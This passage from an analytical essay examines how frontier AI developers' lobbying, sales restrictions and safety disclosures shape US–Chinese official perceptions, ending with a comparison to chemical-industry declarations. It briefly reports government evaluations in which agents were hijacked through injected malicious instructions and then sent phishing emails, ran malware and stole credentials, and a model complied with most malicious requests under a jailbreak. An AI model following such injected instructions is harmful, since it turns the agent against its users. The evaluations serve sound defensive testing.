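Anthropic has gone further than lobbying by restricting its own sales. Its terms already excluded customers in China, but some Chinese companies were using its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore excluded any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not sell. For example, a software firm in Singapore majority-owned by a company headquartered in China would lose access, whatever it used the models for.

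Anthropic said that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that these companies would struggle to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff want. On this view, a company's own intentions are nearly irrelevant. A Chinese official could reply that the Defense Production Act also lets an American president give orders to American companies. By Anthropic's reasoning, the official could then learn little from its safety pledges about how Washington might use the company's models.

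Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese firms is also a costly signal. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the ban was meant to keep Beijing's military and intelligence services from using its technology. The executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In Quek's terms this is an installment cost, because Anthropic keeps losing sales for as long as the ban lasts. The ban shows China that Anthropic distrusts Chinese companies, and it has cost Anthropic more than writing a system card can have.

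Governments restrict access by nationality too. In 2026 the US government briefly limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, said the aim was to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). Washington lifted the limits after Anthropic added safeguards (Zimmermann, 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*), and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Because the government itself set the limits, foreign officials did not have to guess whether a company spoke for its state. They could see that Washington was prepared to cut them off and that it would relent once the model had better safeguards.

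### Companies that lobby the other way

Chip sellers want fewer restrictions. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the American export controls a failure in May 2025, and a year later he joined Trump's delegation to Beijing. Nvidia had a commercial motive, since China's share of its revenue had fallen from more than 20% to around 5%, according to figures cited in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

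American buyers of Chinese models have also lobbied. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) cites nearly 200 American startups that urged Washington not to cut them off from Chinese open-source models. The Chinese ministry used their appeal to argue against American threats of sanctions, and asked Washington to listen to such "objective, rational voices".

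These companies have commercial motives too, so an official who dismisses Anthropic's lobbying as self-interested has equal reason to be wary of Nvidia's. The disagreement shows a foreign reader that American industry has no single position on China, but it reassures Beijing less than it might because even the sales come with conditions. Under American rules from January 2026, chips for China must pass through the United States for testing, and the Fudan researchers report that this heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors.

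### How Chinese officials, scholars and companies responded

Chinese commentators mostly attributed Anthropic's position to business interests. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called *2028* "inexplicably ill-timed" and more like a lobbying document than research. The reporters thought Anthropic wanted to make Chinese developers look like imitators, get Washington to weaken competitors, and win sales abroad. They linked these aims to price, since Anthropic's models reportedly cost dozens of times more to use than DeepSeek's. The article does not mention Anthropic's safety framework or risk reports. Tang and Hu (2026) had reached the same conclusion about Anthropic's motives in a shorter comment on 20 May, *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*.

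The Fudan researchers treated Anthropic's paper as part of a wider debate in Washington, which they said follows a "binary logic" of keeping American dominance and stopping China from catching up. They also called chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. If Chinese officials agree, they will learn more about American intentions from export licences than from system cards.

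Chinese officials have mostly criticized the US government. The Commerce Ministry called the threat of sanctions over distillation "hegemonic behavior" and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao, 2026) reports a milder statement from the foreign ministry, that AI should not become a domain of confrontation between major powers. But according to Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, China's industry ministry singled out Anthropic, warning that its programming tool Claude Code could send users' location and identity to remote servers without consent. The warning and the sales ban may be connected, because a company that excludes customers by nationality has to find out who its customers are.

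Chinese companies have said less. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's accusations of distillation when The Next Web reported on them. Zhipu AI responded to Anthropic's ban by offering Claude's customers free usage if they switched to its models.

Chinese developers also make patriotic arguments. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever and that someone in China had to be at the frontier. Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of iFlytek and a deputy in the national legislature, has urged the government to adopt a national plan for general AI based on home-grown technology. Both men are calling for China to catch up rather than to hold others back, which should worry Americans less. But a developer that is behind has little reason to ask for anything else, and Chinese companies can lobby ministries privately.

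### One company, several audiences

A frontier developer writes for regulators, customers, investors, its own staff and politicians, and a foreign ministry can read most of it. In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons analysed a simple version of this problem, in which one sender makes statements to two audiences that affect the sender only through how the audiences respond. The sender can tailor its message to each audience in private, but in public each audience knows that the other is listening. This can make the sender more believable, because a lie that would please one audience would hurt the sender with the other. It can also make the sender less believable, because an audience that would have trusted a message in private may suspect that it was meant for the other.

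Anthropic sells nothing in China, so harsh criticism of the Communist Party loses it no customers there and may win it support in Congress. Nvidia, by contrast, has to please both governments, and DeepSeek and Tencent want customers abroad. The ban on Chinese-owned customers therefore caused offense and also removed one of the few commercial reasons Anthropic had to care how Chinese readers took its statements.

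Each side also repeats remarks that were not addressed to it. In *2028*, Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, in response to Mythos Preview, that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic used the remark to show Washington how large its opportunity was, while someone trying to reassure China would have treated it as a warning.

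Newspapers then choose which parts of a text their readers see. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow down (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted to give risk prevention time to keep up, an aim that a foreign government worried about accidents should share. But the essay also proposed measures against China that could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) focused on those measures. It also mentioned Amodei's view that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, and one of its experts, Xiang Ligang, called the two positions contradictory. Two days later, Leavy (2026) made the opposite complaint on a British website, that the plan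 would benefit China, in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

### How much lobbying can undo

The updating rule gives a rough idea of the damage. In the earlier example, a company's costly act raised a foreign official's belief in the restraint of its home state from 25% to 32%, after allowing for doubt about attribution. Suppose the official then learns that the same country's AI industry is urging its government to outpace the official's own country. An aggressive state's industry would do this with a probability of 0.8, and a restrained state's with a probability of 0.4 (all numbers are invented). The odds of restraint were 0.47 to 1, so:

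new odds = 0.47 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.23

That is a belief of 19%, lower than if the company had done and said nothing. The order of events makes no difference, because the two ratios multiply to 0.7 either way. The costly act would still have had a net benefit only if the aggressive state's industry had lobbied with a probability below 0.56.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, in a given kind of state, an industry is equally likely to lobby whether or not its companies make costly safety gestures. This assumption could fail in either direction. Companies that think AI is extremely powerful may both take expensive precautions and demand a national lead, whatever their state intends. Or an aggressive state's companies might make safety gestures mainly to cover for their lobbying.

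| Assumption about the lobbying | Probability if the state is restrained | Probability if it is aggressive | Belief in restraint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the costly act | 0.4 | 0.8 | 19% |
| Safety-minded companies usually lobby in either kind of state | 0.75 | 0.85 | 29% |
| Safety gestures with lobbying are typical of aggressive states | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Independent, but only a 30% chance that it reflects the state | 0.54 | 0.66 | 28% |

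In the last row, the official doubts that lobbying reflects the state as much as he doubts that safety measures do, and an industry acting for its own reasons is assumed to lobby with a probability of 0.6. Belief then stays above 25%. It drops steeply to 19% only if the official treats lobbying as better evidence about the state than safety measures are.

Governments sometimes act on what companies lobby for. In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026, based on a Bloomberg report). Eleven days later, Anthropic made similar allegations against three Chinese laboratories. On 23 April, the White House accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale, in a memorandum that built on the companies' allegations, according to The Next Web. The Chinese foreign ministry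 rejected the accusation the next day (Zhou, 2026, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*). The companies' complaint became US government policy within ten weeks, but the government has not adopted any of the promises in their safety frameworks as its own.

Lobbying can also change an official's view of who will win. In the earlier example, the risk that the United States would gain and abuse a decisive advantage was 7.5%, and the foreign government could tolerate 5%. With belief in restraint at 19%, the risk rises to 8.1%. If a plan for a 12-to-24-month lead also raises the official's estimate of the probability that the United States would get such an advantage from 50% to 70%, the risk is 11.4%.

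### Export controls as safety policy

Anthropic's best defence is that a lead over China would make AI safer for everyone. It argues that in a close race companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate, so denying China chips would allow more time for caution. It adds that Chinese developers have been less careful. When CAISI used a common method of getting past safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

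Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, doubts that a large American lead is necessarily safer. His *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* cites a model of an AI race in which adding competitors increases the danger when capability matters little compared with skimping on safety, but can reduce it when capability matters more. The model is only indirect evidence, because it varies the number of competitors and not the size of a lead. Ding also objects, more relevantly here, that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants, especially if governments later need devices on chips to verify an agreement. A reader replied that Ding gives too little weight to AI improving itself, and METR's findings at Anthropic have since strengthened that reply.

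Even if the United States led China in AI, American companies would still be racing each other. Competition in general led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause, and several of its strongest competitors are American.

The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which even a sincere safety policy can frighten a rival. A lead that Anthropic wants for caution looks the same to Beijing as one that Washington wants for dominance. The two would differ in how the leader used the extra months. Anthropic's safety explanation would be much more convincing if the company lobbied for binding limits on American developers as hard as for limits on China, or offered to support looser chip controls in return for verified Chinese restraint. Amodei has taken a step in this direction by calling for a slower pace, though he seeks a wider lead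 in the same essay.

### Commercial motives and candour

If the Chinese commentators are right that Anthropic lobbies for profit, its lobbying reveals little about the American state. Some evidence supports this. Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published *2028* during a legal battle with the US government. The government also ignored Anthropic on H200 chips. Reuters reported at the time of the Beijing summit that the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. A foreign analyst could keep a list of what each company asked for and what Washington then did. If the government mostly followed requests that matched its existing plans, as it may have done on distillation, the analyst would learn little from the lobbying beyond what official policy already showed.

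The commercial explanation does not fully account for Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, which gave up revenue, although a company might accept that loss if the same campaign weakened its cheapest competitors. Anthropic's motives would be clearer if it kept its position even when doing so helped a domestic competitor. A reader who believes Anthropic writes about China to increase its sales should also discount its system cards, since it may write about safety for the same reason.

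Openness about rivalry might make a company's safety statements easier to believe. Anthropic has published a plan for keeping China two years behind, which a developer that wanted only to soothe Beijing would not do, so a reader may conclude that the company says what it thinks. Leaks and court cases occasionally let readers check this by comparing public statements with private ones. The complaints about DeepSeek in OpenAI's leaked memo to the House committee were consistent with what Lehane had written publicly a year earlier. Such consistency gives a Chinese official more reason to believe what the company reports about accidents and failed safeguards, but also what it writes about wanting China to lose.

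## How governments respond to company disclosures

No government seems to have said publicly that an AI company's safety report made it less afraid of a rival state. Governments rarely announce that they have stopped worrying, so the reports may still reassure them, but there is very little direct evidence either way. There is more evidence of alarm, because alarmed governments have asked for talks, tested foreign models and warned their own companies against using them. Most of this evidence dates from 2026 and concerns the United States and China. Much of it comes from unnamed officials or from analysts inferring what officials think, which makes it weaker than evidence from public acts.

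### Mythos and the return of US–China talks

Before 2026, the American and Chinese governments had held official talks on AI only once, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Americans focused on misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions. Many on the American side were dissatisfied, and the Trump administration at first showed little interest in holding more talks.

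In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities in operating systems and other software. By 6 May the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). In the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), officials attributed quiet discussions about an emergency channel to shared alarm over Mythos. Chen reported for Reuters on 13 May that White House officials considered such a channel essential for avoiding conflicts over systems like Mythos. China had proposed a formal dialogue led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister, according to one source briefed on the approach.

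The leaders met in Beijing that week. Lawder reported that their delegations discussed a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Trump afterwards spoke of "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). China announced an AI dialogue, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington had not yet issued a similar statement. The incident channel followed in September, and another high-level exchange was due by November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

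Mythos probably helped to restart the talks, judging by the timing and the officials' own explanations, but it was not the only cause. A summit was already planned, and both sides wanted to discuss chips. By September, after a summer of incidents with rogue agents, the agenda also included AI-directed cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. Bessent thought Beijing was interested in talks because the United States was ahead, and doubted they would happen if China were leading.

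The officials talked about what Mythos could do but hardly mentioned the 244-page system card or the precautions it described, so Anthropic's disclosure worked as a warning. A warning can still be useful, because confidence-building measures need a shared interest and keeping such models away from criminals may be one.

A shared interest in restraint is harder to find between the governments themselves. According to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), both countries were testing frontier models for cyberattacks, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) was already trying out Mythos. Anthropic had also accused Beijing of using Claude to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. When reporters asked Trump whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, he answered, "You know, what they do, we do too." A Chinese official could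 learn more about how the United States might use Mythos from that remark than from the system card.

### How Beijing saw its exclusion

Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, as a precaution. China was not among them, and its exclusion became a grievance. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarises a New York Times report about an unofficial meeting in Singapore in April, where a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access and they refused. US officials said that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the White House National Security Council reacted with alarm. Semafor later wrote that Anthropic had refused to give "Beijing" access, presenting the officials' guess about who was behind the request as fact.

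In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says the Chinese government was sceptical at first and treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting access. Lee says it later worried that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. If this is right, officials became more frightened as they came to believe the disclosure. But Lee is an outside analyst and names no official who changed their mind.

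OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* cites an August Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said Chinese officials saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons. The officials also questioned why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), which summarises the same report, adds that Beijing planned no immediate action against American developers but was drafting responses, such as sanctions, in case Washington acted against Chinese ones.

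In June the US Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", two weeks after restricting it, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Anthropic had chosen the first partners itself. Once a government department was approving them, Chinese officials had more reason to regard Mythos as an asset of the American state.

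One possible remedy is to let China share in the defensive benefits. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, urged Washington to at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella for defensive uses". But access to the model would also give China a hacking tool. As a smaller step, Anthropic could report the flaws it finds in Chinese software to the software's maintainers without sharing the model.

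The clearest Chinese demand about disclosure came on 30 August from Yuyuan Tantian, the commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. It wrote that the United States had to prove, before any "substantive" talks, that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). On this view, voluntary disclosure is not enough, and the American government has to answer for its companies. The account often signals official thinking, but it doesn't speak for the government. The demand may have been a bargaining position, since Chinese officials held talks in September, where the United States proposed a notification system for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

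### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies rescheduled their own switch to those standards for the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

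The Record reported that, after a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency agreed that there was no immediate threat.

The British agency's confirmation matters because companies that sell AI have a reason to exaggerate what it can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign official thinks there is a 50% chance that the weaknesses are as serious as the companies suggest. If the companies would make such a statement 90% of the time when the weaknesses are that serious and 30% of the time when they are not, the statement raises the official's estimate to 75%. If the agency would confirm a serious weakness 90% of the time and an exaggerated one 5% of the time, its confirmation raises the estimate to 98%. But if the official suspects the British of repeating whatever Washington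 tells them, and so thinks the agency would confirm an exaggerated weakness 50% of the time, the estimate rises only to 84%. An official in Paris might assume 5% and an official in Beijing 50%.

Either way, the British agency confirmed that there was a danger but didn't vouch for anyone's intentions. States outside the circle didn't learn from the announcement which algorithms were weak, how long the American government had known, or whether its spies could already exploit the weaknesses. The phrase "no immediate threat to the public" doesn't rule out a threat to a foreign ministry's secret messages. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, which narrowed the possibilities a little.

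American behaviour gave outsiders more evidence. On 2 December the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the post-quantum standards. A foreign government could take this advice seriously because the NSA was giving it to networks it has to protect. That government could also follow the advice without knowing which algorithms were weak, if it trusted US-issued standards.

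According to the New York Times, the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against new attacks. A government would ask for such secrecy whether it wanted to protect everyone or keep a weapon for itself. Telling the home government first was probably the responsible choice, but it left other governments depending on American goodwill, which they were unsure of.

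### How American officials assess Chinese models

US officials can test many Chinese models themselves, so they don't have to rely on what the developers publish. In September 2025, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Its staff downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran the models on servers they controlled, so DeepSeek couldn't watch the tests or change the models. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

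CAISI also tested how easily attackers could hijack an AI agent by feeding it malicious instructions. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than the American frontier models were. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Anthropic cites the 94% compliance rate from the same evaluation as evidence of Chinese carelessness.

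The choice of American models favoured the United States, since three came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast, the host agrees that Chinese safeguards are weaker than the leading American ones, but argues that these two companies raise the American average almost by themselves. The evaluation also served a political purpose when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". None of this makes the measurements wrong, and Concordia later also found DeepSeek behind the frontier. But a Chinese official might see the evaluation as an advertisement for American products, much as an American might see a Chinese evaluation that favoured Chinese models.

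The Republican chairs of two US House committees worried instead about dependence. In a report published on 20 November 2026, they warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and good, The Record reported. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called this a security risk, said that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted the United States to build up its own open models.

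If models were banned based on where they come from, a Chinese developer would gain little from a better system card. Better safety tests would not address the chairmen's worry about dependence either. American businesses were more easily satisfied than the politicians, perhaps because a customer mainly needs the model to work, while a government also has to consider how China could use that dependence in a crisis.

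Some American politicians are suspicious of measures meant to build trust with China. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he would be "very wary" of an AI channel with China because he doubted that it was a trustworthy partner and expected it to steal intellectual property.

### How China assesses American models and documents

China does not appear to have published an official evaluation of an American frontier model comparable to CAISI's work on DeepSeek. The closest equivalent is the industry ministry's warning about Claude Code. The ministry published it through its vulnerability database on 8 July 2026, alleging a built-in backdoor (Bork, *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*). The alert covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, and the ministry called the problem "seriously harmful" (Asokan, 2026, *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude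 Code*).

Anthropic described the code as an experiment to stop unauthorised resellers and protect its models against distillation, and noted that it does not permit the use of Claude Code in China. Quartz (2026) reported that Reddit users had raised the accusation the week before the alert, and that an Anthropic employee then said the experiment had started in March. Both sides agreed that the program had contained code to detect unauthorised users, but disagreed about whether to call it a backdoor or a safeguard. Anthropic has since removed the code. Users drew attention to it before Anthropic did, which was unhelpful for a company that wants foreigners to trust its disclosures.

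Chinese scholars have studied Anthropic's policy documents more closely. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui analyse a June essay in which Dario Amodei proposed compulsory testing of frontier models by outside parties. They accept that this would help with technical risks. But they argue that because Anthropic already does such testing, the rule would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers far more. They also argue that the emphasis on safety would appeal to investors before a stock market listing. They note that Amodei wanted to ban only the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and reason that a ban aimed at the long-term safety of humanity should also cover weapons used against other countries.

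Yao and Guo don't deny the risks Amodei describes, but they discount his proposals because of who gains from them. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) does the same with Anthropic's June call for laboratories to slow down or pause, pointing out that the company had reportedly filed for a share offering days before. The objection about autonomous weapons is the most serious because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. A reader in Beijing can accept that Amodei is sincere and still find that the proposed ban leaves China unprotected.

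These are the views of university researchers, and the ministries may think differently. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry made its remark about "fearmongering" in answer to a question about Amodei's September essay. The ministry did not address whether the dangers in the essay were real. But the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, so some Chinese officials apparently share the worry while rejecting Anthropic's proposals on China.

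In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks that the Chinese and US governments are coming to agree on the importance of AI safety while trusting each other less. Xiao also sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, because companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier risks but only governments can manage a national crisis. A company's disclosures can inform a foreign government about the risks, but the company can't decide how its own government will react to an accident. Xiao therefore suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

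### Testing instead of trusting

Allied governments have also wanted more than documents. After Anthropic announced Mythos, European governments sought access to models like it for their own security testing, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The EU's AI Office later found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their break-ins were insufficient. An allied government can ask for access and sometimes get it, but a rival usually can't unless the developer has published the weights.

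| What a foreign tester can do | Open-weight model | Closed model on general sale | Closed model for selected partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test without the developer's permission | Yes | No: the developer can refuse customers | No |
| Keep the tests secret from the developer | Yes, on its own servers | Usually not | No |
| Remove the safeguards to find out what the model can do | Yes, by further training | No, though testers may get round them | No, unless the developer agrees |
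| Repeat the test on the same version years later | Yes | Only while the developer offers it | Only while the developer offers it |

The United States can test Chinese models more easily than China can test American ones, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. CAISI can examine a DeepSeek model thoroughly, while a Chinese laboratory that wants to test Claude has to get past a ban on Chinese users. Anthropic has good safety reasons for keeping its strongest models closed. Publishing the weights would let foreign governments check a model, but it would also let anyone, including criminals, strip out the safeguards and use it. Testing published weights also reveals nothing about stronger models that the developer has kept back.

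Concordia AI has tried to compare Chinese and American models on the same scale. In November 2025 it launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which initially covered 50 models from 15 Chinese, American and European developers. It uses benchmarks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area it measures how capable a model is and how well its safeguards work, and combines the two in a risk index.

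The platform helps a suspicious government in two ways. The tester sets the same questions for every company, so developers can't pick the tests they do well on. A government that distrusts Concordia can also run similar tests on the open-weight models and compare the results. It can test closed models only if the developer will sell it access, and even then it can't be sure that the version on sale is the one the company uses internally.

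Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that tests for extreme risks in the United States and China are at an early stage and largely unstandardised, and recommends that the two countries start by discussing how to conduct them. If the governments could agree on a test, each could run it on the other country's open models, and they could then debate the results rather than the method.

Even agreed tests can treat companies unequally. According to another article from Fudan University, the White House's pre-release evaluations exempt open-weight models for now, so American developers of open and closed models are not "sitting the same examination".

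### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Research on older rivalries offers some clues about how officials might weigh company documents. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives and interviews to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how the United States judged Soviet intentions under Carter and in Reagan's second term. She found that leaders relied heavily on their own theories and their impressions from meetings, while intelligence services relied more on the adversary's military capabilities. Reagan, for example, came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev partly through their meetings, but American intelligence analysts kept stressing Soviet forces.

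If the same is true of AI, intelligence analysts would pay most attention to the capabilities described in a system card, which are the alarming part. They are also the people most likely to read a 244-page card. A president or party leader is unlikely to read it and may learn more about the other side at a summit.

Experiments suggest that the reader's outlook also matters. In 2018 Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon published an experiment with current and former members of the Israeli parliament. Costly signals affected how resolved the members thought an adversary was, but the size of the effect depended on their foreign policy views, not their military or political experience. The result supports the theory of costly signals, though the experiment concerned threats rather than reassurance.

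In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun studied reassurance through two experiments with members of the American public, using the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals most changed the minds of people who had needed reassurance least, and so pushed opinions further apart. Under the updating rule, two officials can give the same system card different likelihood ratios, because the more suspicious one can more easily imagine a hostile state arranging the disclosure. Costly disclosures by an American company might therefore mainly convince Chinese officials who already favoured cooperation.

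None of these studies tested a document from a private company, and ordinary Americans may judge a rival differently than Chinese officials do. Yarhi-Milo could compare what leaders and intelligence services wrote at the time because the archives had opened. Historians will probably have to wait decades for the equivalent records on Mythos, and may never see the Chinese ones.

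## Chemical industry declarations as a model for AI disclosure

The records on Mythos may stay closed for decades, but the Chemical Weapons Convention offers almost thirty years of evidence about how governments use facts from private companies to reassure each other. The Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons and requires each member to declare the commercial plants that could help to produce them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, receives the declarations and sends inspectors to check some of them. In its guidance, the UK government (2016) describes this checking as a confidence-building measure.

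States make chemical industry declarations using facts that companies supply. If a declaration is false, the state has broken a treaty, so foreign officials don't have to work out whether the company spoke for its government.

### Schedules and thresholds

The Convention lists the chemicals it monitors in three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). Schedule 2 chemicals fall between the two. A fourth group covers plants that make other organic chemicals. The table shows the main thresholds and figures for 2024 from OPCW (2025).

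| Group | Yearly production that a state must declare | Declared facilities | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nearly all, except small research amounts | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes in most cases | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |
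| Total | | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 |

The schedules determine which plants the OPCW watches, but the ban on chemical weapons also covers unlisted poisons, including newly invented ones. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin that isn't on the schedules. The OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026)).

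### One plant and its paperwork

Thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, is used in inks and dyes but can also be used to make mustard gas. A British company that makes 12 tonnes of it a year has to report to the national authority, an office in the energy ministry, because the declaration threshold is 1 tonne. The company can't avoid this by dividing production among several plants on the same site, because the authority adds up their output. In an example from the UK government (2025), three plants that expect to make 20, 25 and 15 kg of a chemical with a 100 kg threshold have nothing to declare, because the total is 60 kg.

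Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the company reports the site's owner and address, the plant's capacity, the quantities it made and what they were for. Britain must send this to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. The annex also requires Britain to send a forecast at least 60 days before each new year and to declare any extra production five days before it starts.

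Sites are open to inspection from ten times the declaration threshold, or 10 tonnes for thiodiglycol, so this site qualifies. Its first inspection should come within a year of its first declaration. After that the OPCW chooses when to return, considering how toxic the chemicals are and how easily the plant could switch to making weapons, and it must keep the timing unpredictable. In 2024 the OPCW visited 18% of the Schedule 2 sites open to inspection. If it chose sites at random at that rate every year, each would have a 63% chance of at least one visit in five years. For plants in the fourth group, where the rate was 3%, the chance would be 14%.

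Britain gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours. They can examine storage areas, pipes, waste and the outside of the reaction vessels, and check production records. They look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, quantities that don't match the declaration, and signs that someone has diverted thiodiglycol to a forbidden use. They can take samples, though only six of the 200 inspections in 2024 included sampling. Within ten days they write a factual report, and Britain can attach its comments.

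The 200 inspections recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for doubts about compliance that inspectors could not resolve. But 11 left issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Errors in declarations also led them to visit three plants that did not qualify for inspection. The inspectors found no sign of weapons, but more than half of the declarations they checked were incomplete. An AI company's honest report could easily have as many gaps, and they might go unnoticed without a visit.

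### What other governments see

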